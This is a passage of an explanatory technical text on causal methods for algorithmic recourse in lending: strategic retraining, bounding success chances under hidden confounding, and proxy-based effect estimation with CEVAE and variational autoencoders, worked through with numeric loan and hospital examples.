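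The researchers set a lower cost for changing the effect, so the size of the drop shows how bad the problem can be but gives little evidence of how often it occurs. Real lenders' models may use fewer features that people can easily manipulate.

### Training a model that expects people to act

A lender could also plan for the response to its advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, published in July 2026, models this as a loop in which a lender sets a scoring rule, people act on its advice, and the lender retrains. The rule is a weighted sum w·x of a person's features. Each person chooses the action a that maximises her new score minus a cost, aᵀCa/κ, where the matrix C sets how costly each change is and a larger κ makes every change cheaper. The matrices G_x and G_y add up all the direct and indirect effects of an action on the features and on the true outcome. The best action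 has a closed form:

a* = (κ/2)·C⁻¹·G_x·w

The aim is a stable model, one that the lender would get again if it retrained after people had responded. The simplest way to find one is to retrain repeatedly. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* proves that this converges if κ is small enough. κ must be smaller when actions are easy or when their effects multiply through the causal graph. Under the same condition, the stable model is close to the best one the lender could choose if it anticipated people's responses.

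The experiments used a version of the seven-feature loan population from Karimi and colleagues' tests and a dataset of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. Repeated retraining converged for every κ tested on the Taiwan data, but on the loan data it converged for small values and not for κ = 5, 10 or 15. The proof guarantees convergence only for κ below about 10⁻⁸ on either dataset, so it covers almost none of the cases that converged. The stable model's advantage over a model trained only on the original data grew as actions became easier to take.

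The paper's summary states that accounting for causal effects reduces incentives to game the model, but no experiment measures gaming. Neither dataset is well suited to measuring it, because neither contains a feature known to affect the prediction but not the outcome. In the loan data, a formula computes the outcome from loan size, loan duration, income and savings. In the Taiwan data, the outcome is the output of a regression on all the features.

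The closed form also limits what the framework can represent. The expression for a* does not contain x, so everyone gets the same advice and their features shift by the same amount. A uniform shift leaves the correlations between features and outcomes unchanged. If the scoring rule had a constant the lender could freely adjust, retraining with squared error would change only that constant. The damage in the hospital example occurred because only refused people acted, which broke the link between symptoms and infection.

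### What each method needs to know

All of these methods ask for more than the basic optimisation problem does, either about the outcome or about what happens later.

| Method | Causal knowledge | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Copula with a chosen τ | Graph of the features | First applications |
| Copula with an estimated τ | Graph of the features | First applications and some before-and-after pairs |
| Prediction without a copula | Graph of the features | Many before-and-after pairs |
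| ICR, individual version | Every equation, including the outcome's | The person's current features |
| ICR, group version | Graph that includes the outcome | First applications with outcomes |
| Stable model | Linear equations for the features and the outcome | First applications with outcomes |

The before-and-after pairs exist only once people have acted, so the first people to receive advice bear the risk that it is wrong. A lender could reduce that risk by first recommending actions that work across a wide range of τ.

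Outcomes can also be hard to observe or define. A lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and the people who need advice are those it refused. König and colleagues note that in hiring the outcome is not clearly defined, since employers may disagree about what makes someone qualified. They still argue that any method for guiding action needs causal knowledge, so this requirement is no reason to prefer a method that ignores the outcome.

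A lender without structural equations could still follow the main practical recommendation, which is to advise changes only to causes of the outcome. The lender would have to sort features into causes and effects, which is easier than estimating how strongly each cause influences the outcome. Late payments on other loans, for example, are more plausibly a sign of financial trouble than a cause of it.

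The sorting can go wrong when a feature and the outcome share a hidden cause. If savers repay only because of their steady habits, a graph that omits those habits would wrongly show an arrow from savings to repayment, and ICR would recommend saving more.

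## Recourse when features share hidden causes

A hidden cause behind two features can also ruin advice. Suppose that family money raises people's incomes, by paying for better schooling, and also adds to their savings through gifts. In thousands of dollars, savings follow S := 0.2·I + U_S, and income I has no recorded causes. The noise terms of income and savings have a covariance of 30, because family money is part of both, and income has a variance of 100. A lender that fits a straight line to its records will find a slope of

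0.2 + Cov(U_I, U_S) / Var(I) = 0.2 + 30/100 = 0.5

The earlier applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 20, and needs I + 2S ≥ 130. With a slope of 0.5, the lender again predicts that a raise to 70 will be just enough, because it expects her savings to reach 30. But the raise doesn't bring her any more family money, so her savings reach only 24. Her score is 70 + 48 = 118, and the lender refuses her again. She needed an income of about $78,600 to be approved.

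The safety margin in the Gaussian-process method doesn't protect against a hidden cause, because it covers only uncertainty about the fitted curve, which shrinks as records accumulate. If the hidden cause pushed income and savings in opposite directions, the fitted slope would be too low and the method would recommend too large a raise. Only advice to change savings directly is safe, since savings affect no other feature.

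### Three kinds of graph

Double-headed arrows in a causal graph show which features share a hidden cause. For education E, income I and savings S, the graph could look like any of these:

| Confounding | Double-headed arrows | What the graph implies about the noise terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | all three are independent |
| Partial | E ↔ I and I ↔ S | U_E and U_S are independent |
| Full | E ↔ I, I ↔ S and E ↔ S | nothing |

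The methods in earlier sections assume the first row. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow the other two and make no assumption about the form of the equations. Their method needs the causal graph with its double-headed arrows, the distribution of the features in the population, and features that take a limited number of values. It computes the lowest and highest chance of success that fit this information, instead of a single prediction.

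### Four ways to respond to an action

Let X be 1 if a person has a permanent job and 0 if the job is temporary. Let Y be 1 if her savings reach the lender's minimum, and suppose the lender approves anyone with Y = 1. In the records, 20% of temporary workers and 70% of permanent workers have enough savings. An applicant has X = 0 and Y = 0, and the lender wants to know whether a permanent job would get her approved.

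Her noise term U_Y could contain any number of things, such as her rent, habits and family. But her job and savings are both binary, so her savings can respond to her job in only four ways, one for each function from {0, 1} to {0, 1}. Balke and Pearl introduced these response functions in 1994 to replace noise terms of unknown form.

| Type | Enough savings in temporary work? | Enough savings in a permanent job? | Share of people |
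|---|---|---|---|
| Never | no | no | a |
| Helped | no | yes | b |
| Hurt | yes | no | c |
| Always | yes | yes | d |

A person of the "hurt" type might save only because her work is insecure, and stop once she has a permanent job.

If there is no confounding, the types have the same shares among temporary workers and permanent employees. The records then give

c + d = 0.2
b + d = 0.7
a + b + c + d = 1

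The applicant has too little savings while in temporary work, so her type is "never" or "helped". A permanent job works only if she is "helped", which has probability b / (a + b) = b / 0.8. Since b = 0.7 − d and d lies between 0 and 0.2, b lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Her chance of success is therefore between 0.625 and 0.875.

The low end applies if a permanent job hurts nobody, and the high end if it hurts everyone who now saves enough in temporary work. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), give the general formula. If p₀ is the share with Y = 1 among people with X = 0, and p₁ is the share among people with X = 1, then

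max(0, p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) ≤ chance of success ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

With full confounding, the hidden cause may affect both who gets a permanent job and who saves, so the shares may differ between the two groups. Let a₀, b₀, c₀ and d₀ be the shares among temporary workers. The records show that a₀ + b₀ = 0.8 and c₀ + d₀ = 0.2, but the 70% figure for permanent employees no longer constrains these shares. The applicant's chance is b₀ / 0.8, which can be anything from 0 to 1 because b₀ can be anything from 0 to 0.8. At one extreme, temporary workers without savings would not save enough in any job, and the permanent employees have savings because of family money. At the other, all of those temporary workers would save enough in permanent jobs.

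### The linear programme

With more features, a person's type r is a combination of response functions, one for each feature. (For a feature with no causes, this is just a value.) The type fixes both her current features and x′(r), the features she would have after the action. The unknowns are the population shares q_r, and von Kügelgen and colleagues find the lower bound by solving

minimise Σ q_r·h(x′(r)) / p(x), summed over the types r that produce the applicant's features x
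subject to q_r ≥ 0, and Σ q_r = p(v) over the types that produce v, for every feature vector v

Here h is the score from the lender's model and p(v) is the share of people with features v. The constraints make the causal model reproduce the observed distribution. The unknowns appear only in weighted sums, so this is a linear programme, and standard solvers can find the exact minimum. Maximising the same expression gives the upper bound.

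Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest recommending the lowest-cost action whose lower bound exceeds the decision threshold of 0.5. This guarantees success only on average. In the job example without confounding, the lower bound of 0.625 exceeds the threshold, but up to 37.5% of the applicants who followed the advice could be refused again. A lender with a yes-or-no model would do better to require a higher lower bound, such as 0.9.

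Under full confounding, the lower bound can be found without the linear programme. Each type produces exactly one current feature vector, so the only constraint on the types that fit the applicant is that their shares add up to p(x). The minimum is reached when all of that share is on the type with the worst outcome. The lower bound is therefore the lowest score that the lender's model gives to any feature vector the action could lead to, where a downstream feature may take any value once one of its direct causes has changed. The lender's other records do not affect the bound, however many there are. An action passes only if the applicant would be approved whatever happened downstream, so a guarantee on average is also a guarantee for every individual.

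Von Kügelgen and colleagues report finding actions with lower bounds above 0.5 under hidden confounding in preliminary experiments, for some models and some people, but they give no figures. Under full confounding, such actions are exactly the ones that don't depend on the uncertain side effects.

### Why partial confounding is more useful and harder to solve

Records can help if some features do not share a hidden cause. Suppose a training course affects whether a person gets a permanent job, and the job affects her savings. Hidden motivation influences both who takes the course and who gets a permanent job, but savings share no hidden cause with either. The applicant has not taken the course, has temporary work and has too little savings.

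| Action | Chance of success, full confounding | Chance of success, partial confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Get a permanent job | 0 to 1 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| Take the course | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.875 |

The earlier calculation applies to the link from job to savings, because that link is unconfounded. The course is the step she controls, but its link to her job is confounded, so taking it might do nothing for her.

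To use such knowledge, the solver must search only distributions in which certain response functions are independent. Because the probabilities of independent functions multiply, the objective and the constraints contain products of unknowns, and the problem is no longer linear. It is also not convex, meaning that a mixture of two permitted solutions may not be permitted. For example, two coins that always land heads are independent, and so are two coins that always land tails. But if one of these pairs is chosen at random and tossed, each coin's result reveals the other's.

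In a non-convex problem, a solver that improves its answer in small steps can get stuck at a local minimum that is not the lowest overall. This error is dangerous for a lower bound, because the bound would be too high and the lender would promise more than the data support. Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose a branch-and-bound solver, which splits the problem into regions and discards those that cannot contain the minimum. They leave the question of guarantees open.

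Their formula for partial confounding has a flaw as well. For E ↔ I and I ↔ S, they write the distribution of the response functions R as

P(R_E) · P(R_I | R_E) · P(R_S | R_I)

Suppose the hidden causes are two independent coin flips. R_E depends on the first, R_S on the second, and R_I on whether the two match. Education and savings then share no hidden cause, as the graph requires. But among people with the same R_I, R_E reveals R_S, which the formula does not allow. The true model can therefore lie outside the set the solver searches, and the lower bound can be too high. Replacing the formula with P(R_E) · P(R_S) · P(R_I | R_E, R_S) would fix this case.

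*Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) solves the general problem by keeping the hidden causes in the model as variables. It proves that for discrete features, each hidden cause needs only a finite number of values to represent every possible counterfactual distribution. This number is the product of the response-function counts for all the features that hidden causes link together, directly or through a chain. For three binary features Z → X → Y, with one hidden cause behind Z and Y and another behind X and Y, each hidden cause needs 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 values. Solving a polynomial programme then gives exact bounds, but this can take exponentially long, so the paper approximates the bounds by random sampling.

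More recent software reduces the risk of a false minimum. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) lists Autobounds, a Python program by Duarte and colleagues that accepts any discrete graph and reports how far its answer could be from the exact one. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) explains that the branch-and-bound solvers behind this approach give valid bounds even if they stop early, so a lender can rely on these bounds, though they are wider than necessary.

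### Discrete features and fast growth

A feature with K possible values, whose direct causes have K₁, K₂ and so on, has K^(K₁·K₂·…) response functions. The number grows very fast:

| Values per feature | One direct cause | Two direct causes | Three direct causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 27 | 19,683 | 7.6 trillion |
| 4 | 256 | 4.3 billion | 3 × 10³⁸ |

The numbers of types for each feature multiply together. Four binary features, each affecting all the later ones, give 2 × 4 × 16 × 256 = 32,768 types. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider their approach feasible only for a few features with a few values each.

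Income and savings therefore have to be divided into bands, which introduces errors. If the top income band runs from $60,000 to $200,000, the savings of people in it reflect an average income well above $60,000. An applicant who raises their income just enough to enter the band would save less than calculated. Narrower bands reduce this error but increase the number of response functions.

Two other approaches make the problem smaller. *The Causal Marginal Polytope for Bounding Treatment Effects* (2022) models small groups of variables and requires only that overlapping groups be consistent. This drops some constraints, which can widen the bounds, but they still contain the true effect. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) works directly with the joint distribution of counterfactual outcomes, which turns the problem back into a linear programme and removes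 the need for an explicit graph. Both are general tools for bounding causal effects, so a lender using them for recourse would have to compute bounds for every candidate action and compare costs.

### Narrowing the range

Recorded features that the action can't change can narrow the bounds, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose that half of the people in each job group have children, and that there is no confounding among parents or among people without children. Among parents, no temporary workers and 50% of permanent employees have enough savings, compared with 40% and 90% among people without children. Averaging the two gives the earlier 20% and 70%. The formula then gives an applicant with children a chance of exactly 50%, and one without children a chance between 83% and 100%.

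Another option is sensitivity analysis, which assumes that confounding exists but limits its strength. Let s be the share of temporary workers who would have enough savings in a permanent job. Without confounding, s would be 0.7, the share among permanent employees. For any s, the applicant's chance of success lies between max(0, s − 0.2) / 0.8 and min(s, 0.8) / 0.8. The lender can then calculate how far s could be from 0.7 before the advice is no longer worth giving.

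| Largest difference between s and 0.7 | Lowest chance of success | Highest chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% |

The advice meets the 0.5 threshold only if hidden causes shift s by less than 10 percentage points. No record can confirm this, but someone who knows the local job market could judge whether it is plausible. Researchers have developed sensitivity analysis further for fairness, where similar counterfactual questions arise. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) bounds the effects of a sensitive attribute, such as race, when hidden causes may link it to the other features and to the outcome.

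An experiment can determine s. Suppose that half of all people have permanent jobs, and a randomised trial finds that 50% of people would have enough savings if everyone had one. Permanent employees account for 0.5 × 70% = 35 percentage points, so temporary workers account for the other 15, and s = 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. The applicant's chance of success is then between 12.5% and 37.5%. From the records alone, it could have been anything from 0 to 100%, and a lender that assumed no confounding would have told her at least 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues' method accepts any mix of observational and experimental data. In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), each experiment adds a constraint to the polynomial programme.

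Lenders can run some experiments more easily than others. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, by Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues, studies unfair loan terms and suggests small trials to check its assumption of no hidden confounders. Such trials are practical because lenders set the terms themselves. Lenders can't assign people permanent jobs, but they could offer a free course to randomly chosen applicants and see who then gets a permanent job.

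### Generative models with hidden causes

Most recourse research still assumes no hidden confounders. Plečko and colleagues restrict their 2026 framework to independent noise terms. Li and colleagues warn that a hidden confounder can leave the true graph off their list of candidates, so advice that passes under every candidate may still fail.

Outside recourse, Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues (2025) extend neural causal models to hidden causes in *DeCaFlow*. Their model combines causal normalizing flows, which convert features into noise terms and back, with variational inference, which estimates a hidden variable's distribution from the observed ones. They train it once, on ordinary records and a causal graph, and can then use it for many different questions. They prove that it gives correct estimates for every effect that do-calculus can identify. Do-calculus is a set of three rules for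 turning a question about an intervention into one about observed data. In the earlier drug example, such rules justify adjusting for blood pressure when resistance is hidden. Where do-calculus is not enough, DeCaFlow can use proxies, the measured traces of a hidden confounder, as CEVAE does. It outperformed existing methods on several datasets, including one with three hidden confounders and tens of observed variables.

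Almodóvar and colleagues also prove that DeCaFlow can identify a counterfactual whenever it can identify the matching interventional effect. This result depends heavily on the form of the equations. In the job example without confounding, the records determine the average effect of a permanent job, but the applicant's own chance could still be anywhere from 62.5% to 87.5%. Causal normalizing flows avoid such a range by assuming that each feature is continuous and increases with its own noise term. The equivalent assumption in the job example, that a permanent job hurts nobody, gives exactly 62.5%.

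DeCaFlow is suited to continuous features, while the bounding methods need discrete ones, and loan files contain both. Flows can do badly on discrete data. In a test by *CausalProfiler* (2025) with 10 to 15 binary features, a causal normalizing flow's counterfactual predictions had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.20 for a diffusion model. *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) uses flows for a hidden cause that takes only a few values, such as whether a person's family has money. Its model gives each value its own bell curve in the space of noise terms, which lets it separate differences between the hidden groups from the effect of one feature on another.

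CARMA, the network that recommends actions in about a millisecond, can work with any trained causal model whose outputs change smoothly with its inputs. A lender with continuous features could in principle replace its flow with DeCaFlow. The lender would still need to know where the hidden causes belong in the graph and which recorded features are proxies for them, and it could not learn either from the records alone.

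## CEVAE: estimating treatment effects from proxies of a hidden confounder

Besides bounds and experiments, a third way to deal with a hidden cause is to use its proxies. For example, a hospital may never ask its patients how well off they are, but it often has their postcodes and job titles. *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) introduced CEVAE, the causal effect variational autoencoder, to estimate the effect of a treatment from such records. CEVAE estimates the average effect of one treatment on one outcome and doesn't recommend actions.

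### The proxy graph

CEVAE assumes a causal graph with four arrows:

Z → X, Z → t, Z → y, t → y

Z is the hidden confounder, X the recorded proxies, t the treatment (1 or 0) and y the outcome. In the example from Louizos and colleagues, Z is socio-economic status, X is last year's income and place of residence, t is a medication and y is death. Socio-economic status affects which drugs a patient can get and how healthy they are.

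X causes nothing in this graph, so changing a patient's postcode would change neither her treatment nor her outcome. That is reasonable if the postcode only reflects wealth, but X usually contains every recorded feature, and some of these are probably causes. Age, for example, affects both what doctors prescribe and who survives. CEVAE has no arrow from age to survival, so Z has to capture the relevant information about age.

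### Why adjusting for a proxy is not enough

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are well off (Z = 1) and half are not (Z = 0). The hospital records only whether a patient lives in a prosperous area (X = 1), which matches Z for 80% of patients in each group. Doctors give a new drug to 75% of the well-off patients and 25% of the others. The chance of recovery is

P(y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.1·t + 0.5·Z

The drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, so the true effect is 0.10. But 67.5% of treated patients recover, compared with 32.5% of untreated patients. This raw difference of 0.35 is larger than the true effect because most treated patients are well off.

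Comparing patients within each type of area seems the obvious remedy. With 10,000 patients, the records would look like this:

| Area | Drug | Patients | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous (X = 1) | yes | 3,250 | 2,475 | 76.2% |
| Prosperous (X = 1) | no | 1,750 | 850 | 48.6% |
| Other (X = 0) | yes | 1,750 | 900 | 51.4% |
| Other (X = 0) | no | 3,250 | 775 | 23.8% |

The difference is 27.6 percentage points in both types of area, so the adjusted estimate is 0.276. This is closer to the truth than 0.35, but still nearly three times the true effect. In the prosperous areas, 92% of the treated patients are well off, compared with 57% of the untreated ones, so the comparison still mixes the drug's effect with the effect of wealth. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012) explains that adjusting for a proxy leaves the path t ← Z → y open in the causal graph,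 and that a larger sample does not close it.

Better proxies improve the adjusted estimate. If the area matched Z for 90% of patients, the estimate would be 0.207. Adjusting for three proxies that each match Z for 80% of patients, with independent errors, gives 0.195. ChiRho's tutorial *Causal effect variational autoencoder* describes the ideal case, in which the proxies determine the confounder exactly and grouping people by the proxies is the same as grouping them by the confounder.

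The bias can also cancel out. In an example from Louizos and colleagues, a patient recovers if she is well off or treated, but not both. With the proportions used here, adjusting for area gives a recovery rate of 32% with the drug and 32% without it. Both rates should be 50%, but the estimated effect of zero is correct. Louizos and colleagues point out that this happens only because the proxy is equally accurate in both groups.

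### Effect restoration

If the hospital knows how often the proxy is wrong, it can remove the bias completely. Pearl calls this effect restoration and adapts the main step from the epidemiologists Greenland and Lash. Take any group of patients with the same treatment and the same outcome, and let n stand for a number of patients. Then

n(X = 1) = 0.8·n(Z = 1) + 0.2·n(Z = 0)
n(X = 0) = 0.2·n(Z = 1) + 0.8·n(Z = 0)

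The four coefficients form the error matrix. The hospital knows the left-hand sides, so it can solve for the numbers on the right, which amounts to inverting the matrix:

n(Z = 1) = [0.8·n(X = 1) − 0.2·n(X = 0)] / 0.6
n(Z = 0) = [0.8·n(X = 0) − 0.2·n(X = 1)] / 0.6

Among treated patients who recovered, 2,475 live in prosperous areas and 900 live elsewhere. The formulas give (1,980 − 180) / 0.6 = 3,000 well-off patients and (720 − 495) / 0.6 = 375 others. Repeating this for the other groups gives a table of the hidden variable:

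| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well off (Z = 1) | 3,750 | 3,000 (80%) | 1,250 | 875 (70%) | 0.10 |
| Others (Z = 0) | 1,250 | 375 (30%) | 3,750 | 750 (20%) | 0.10 |

The hospital still can't tell which individual patients are well off, but it has recovered the totals, and the adjustment formula requires only those.

The result depends heavily on the error rates. If the hospital assumed a different accuracy for the proxy, the same records would give a different effect:

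| Assumed accuracy of X | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.276 |
| 90% | 0.227 |
| 80% (true) | 0.10 |
| 75% | −0.07 |
| 70% | none, because one group would have −281 patients |

The records therefore rule out some error rates, as Pearl notes, but not many. Every proxy accuracy from about 73% to 100% fits them exactly. Without outside information, the drug's effect could be anything from −0.18 to 0.28, even if the hospital knew that the proxy was equally accurate in both groups.

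The method has three other requirements. First, the proxy's errors must depend only on Z, so that a well-off patient is equally likely to live in a prosperous area whether or not she took the drug and whether or not she recovered. Pearl also gives a version for errors that vary with treatment and outcome, but it requires a separate error matrix for each combination. Second, the proxy needs at least as many values as the confounder. Third, it must carry some information about the confounder, since a proxy that matched Z only half the time would make the divisor zero. An accuracy of 55% would make the divisor 0.1, which would magnify chance variation in the counts, so the hospital would need far more patients.

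### Where the error rates can come from

The hospital could measure wealth properly for a small sample of patients and compare the results with their areas. *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (Kuroki and Pearl, 2014) derives conditions under which proxies are enough without such a study. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) keeps the assumption that the error mechanism is known, but extends the method to continuous confounders. The proxy must be a one-to-one function of the confounder plus independent noise, and the noise can follow most common distributions. A proxy that depended on the square of the confounder would fail, because a value and its negative have the same square.

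With two proxies, the hospital may not need the error rates. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) prove this in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* for proxies that are independent of each other given the confounder. Suppose the hospital also records whether a patient has a professional job (V = 1), and that V matches Z 70% of the time. Half of all patients have professional jobs. Among treated patients, the share is 66.9% in prosperous areas and 47.1% elsewhere.

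The hospital can mix the two treated groups so that exactly half of the mixture have professional jobs. This takes 14.4% from prosperous areas and 85.6% from elsewhere. Because V depends only on Z, half of the people in this mixture must also be well off, as in the whole population. Their recovery rate is

0.144 × 76.2% + 0.856 × 51.4% = 55%

For untreated patients the weights are reversed and the rate is 45%, so the effect is 0.10. The calculation uses only recorded quantities. It requires that V is related to the treatment only through Z and that the job shares differ between areas, which the hospital can check.

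With three independent proxies, the records can determine the entire joint distribution, including the hidden variable. Miao and colleagues describe this as a well-known result about latent classes. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) builds on it to handle a continuous treatment, such as a dose, and a confounder with a limited number of categories.

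### Variational autoencoders

Most of these methods require either that the confounder have a known, limited number of categories or that all the relationships be linear with normally distributed noise. CEVAE instead uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). The CVAE that Karimi and colleagues trained to predict a feature from its causes is a conditional version of this model. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* as a general way to learn models with hidden variables.

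A VAE describes how a record x might have been generated. It first draws a hidden variable z from a simple distribution called the prior, usually a standard bell curve in each dimension. A neural network called the decoder then turns z into a probability distribution for x. Because the decoder can transform z in complicated ways, even a simple prior can produce very complicated data.

Training means finding the decoder weights that make the actual records as probable as possible. The probability of one record is

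p(x) = ∫ p(x | z)·p(z) dz

This integral covers every possible value of z. If z has 20 dimensions and a computer tries ten values per dimension, it must run the decoder 10²⁰ times per record.

Most values of z contribute almost nothing, because they could hardly have produced that record. The encoder therefore takes x and outputs a distribution q(z | x) over the values of z that probably produced it. This is usually a bell curve with a mean μ and standard deviation σ for each dimension. Kingma and Welling train both networks to maximise

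E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the record from values of z drawn from the encoder. The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's output and the prior. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The penalty keeps the encoder's output close to the prior unless moving away from it improves the first term by more than it increases the penalty.

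The sum of the two terms is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It never exceeds log p(x), and the gap between them is the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the correct one, p(z | x). In the hospital example, p(x) = 0.5 for a patient in a prosperous area, so log p(x) = −0.693. Given only her area, the chance that she is well off is 80%.

| Encoder's probability that Z = 1 | First term | Penalty | ELBO |
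|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | −0.500 | 0.193 | −0.693 |
| 50% | −0.916 | 0 | −0.916 |

The correct encoder reduces the gap to zero. Raising the ELBO tends to improve both the decoder's model of the data and the encoder's inference of z, which Kingma and Welling (2019) describe as getting two for one in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*.

Because the ELBO depends on random draws of z, training meets the same difficulty as the gradient search for recourse, and the solution is the same. Kingma and Welling write each draw as

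z = μ + σ·ε

where ε is a random number from a standard bell curve. This is called the reparameterisation trick.

### The parts of CEVAE

CEVAE is a VAE that follows the proxy graph, with one decoder for each arrow that leaves Z. By default, z has 20 dimensions, each with an independent standard normal prior.

The proxy decoder gives each recorded feature its own distribution, of a type that suits the feature, and treats the features as independent given z:

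p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) · p(x₂ | z) · …

The treatment decoder is a network f₁ whose output the logistic function σ(·) converts into a probability:

P(t = 1 | z) = σ(f₁(z))

The outcome decoder has two networks, f₂ for treated people and f₃ for untreated people. For a yes-or-no outcome,

P(y = 1 | t, z) = σ(t·f₂(z) + (1 − t)·f₃(z))

For a continuous outcome, the expression in brackets is the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed variance. Louizos and colleagues took the split from TARnet, an earlier network for treatment effects. A single network that received t alongside the 20 dimensions of z could fit the outcomes fairly well while making almost no use of t. The version of CEVAE in Pyro, an open-source library for probabilistic models, also uses separate networks so that it can handle treated and untreated groups of very different sizes.

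The encoder, q(z | x, t, y), takes the treatment and outcome as well as the proxies, because all three are effects of Z and so carry information about it. In the hospital example, a patient from a prosperous area has an 80% chance of being well off. The chance rises to 92% if she also received the drug, and to 97% if she recovered too. The encoder uses the same first layers for everyone and separate last layers for treated and untreated people.

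### The training objective

For each person in the data, CEVAE draws z from the encoder and adds up five terms:

log p(x | z) + log p(t | z) + log p(y | t, z) + log p(z) − log q(z | x, t, y)

- The first term rewards values of z from which the decoder can reproduce the proxies.
- The second rewards values of z that predict who got the treatment.
- The third rewards values of z that, together with the treatment, predict the outcome.
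- The last two form the penalty from the ordinary VAE. On average, they equal minus the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior.

An ordinary VAE trained on the proxies alone would use z to describe whatever varies most among them, which might have nothing to do with the treatment. The second and third terms push z towards information relevant to confounding. The strength of this push may depend on the data, since a dataset with 50 proxies contributes 50 proxy terms but only one term each for treatment and outcome.

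This objective leaves a gap. A new patient has a postcode and a job title, but no treatment or outcome yet, so the encoder lacks two of its inputs. Louizos and colleagues add two auxiliary networks. One, q(t | x), predicts the treatment from the proxies, and the other, q(y | x, t), predicts the outcome from the proxies and the treatment. They train both on the recorded values by adding two more terms to the objective:

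log q(t | x) + log q(y | x, t)

These are ordinary predictions with no causal meaning. The difference q(y | x, 1) − q(y | x, 0) is the biased comparison within areas, which is 0.276 in the hospital example, and CEVAE never uses it as an estimate of the effect.

Louizos and colleagues ended training when the lower bound stopped improving on held-out data. They could not use the error in the estimated effect for this, because the true effect is unknown in a real study.

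### From a trained model to an effect

To estimate the effect for people with proxies x, CEVAE repeats four steps:

1. Draw a treatment from q(t | x).
2. Draw an outcome from q(y | x, t).
3. Draw a value of z from the encoder, using x and the two draws.
4. Give z to both outcome networks and take the difference between the predicted outcomes.

The average over 100 repetitions is the CATE for those proxies. Averaging over everyone in the data gives the ATE.

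The treatment drawn in step 1 only helps to choose z. Step 4 sets the treatment to 1 and then to 0 with the same z, which is an intervention in the model. The first three steps amount to drawing z from its distribution given x alone. In the hospital example, 65% of patients in prosperous areas get the drug, and 92.3% of those are well off, compared with 57.1% of the untreated ones. The sampling therefore gives

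0.65 × 92.3% + 0.35 × 57.1% = 80%

which is the share of all patients in prosperous areas who are well off. For these patients, the outcome networks would ideally give a recovery rate of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% with the drug and 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% without it, and the effect is 0.10. The naive comparison goes wrong because it uses 92.3% for the treated patients and 57.1% for the untreated ones.

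### Theorem 1 and its premise

Louizos and colleagues justify this calculation with a theorem. If one recovers the joint distribution p(Z, X, t, y), then one recovers the CATE under the proxy graph. The proof starts by splitting the outcome under treatment according to the value of Z:

p(y | X, do(t = 1)) = ∫ p(y | X, do(t = 1), Z) · p(Z | X, do(t = 1)) dZ

Two replacements remove the interventions. Among people with the same Z and X, nothing else affects both treatment and outcome, so setting the treatment gives the same outcomes as observing it. And the treatment is not a cause of Z or X, so setting it leaves the distribution of Z given X as it was. This gives

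p(y | X, do(t = 1)) = ∫ p(y | X, t = 1, Z) · p(Z | X) dZ

Both factors on the right come from the joint distribution. Since X affects y only through Z in this graph, the first factor simplifies to p(y | t = 1, Z), which the outcome networks estimate. The same argument works for t = 0, and the difference between the two means is the CATE. The proof also holds if X affects the treatment, because the intervention removes every arrow into t.

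This is the standard back-door adjustment, with Z in place of the recorded confounders. All the difficulty is in the premise, because the data contain X, t and y but never Z. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) makes this criticism, calling identification trivial once one assumes that the joint distribution is known.

The hospital example shows how strong the premise is. Proxy accuracies of 75%, 80% and 90% give three different joint distributions, with effects of −0.07, 0.10 and 0.227, but all three imply exactly the same records. The theorem holds for each of them, so it can't be used to identify the correct one. Training can't identify it either, because the data are equally probable under all three. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) examines whether CEVAE finds the correct effect as the amount of data grows.

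Louizos and colleagues explicitly assume that the joint distribution can be approximately recovered from the observations. They acknowledge that this is impossible if the confounder is unrelated to the recorded variables, and they list cases from earlier research in which it is possible. These include having three independent views of the confounder, and having binary hidden causes that can each independently switch on the recorded features.

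### The case for a flexible model

Louizos and colleagues give up the guarantees of effect restoration because, they argue, those guarantees depend on facts about the confounder that are unknown. Effect restoration requires knowing how many categories the confounder has, or assuming a linear model with Gaussian noise. But socio-economic status might be continuous or a set of ranks. It might also have two dimensions, an economic one (wealth and income) and a social one (education and cultural capital). If the hospital assumes two categories and there are really five, the guarantee no longer applies.

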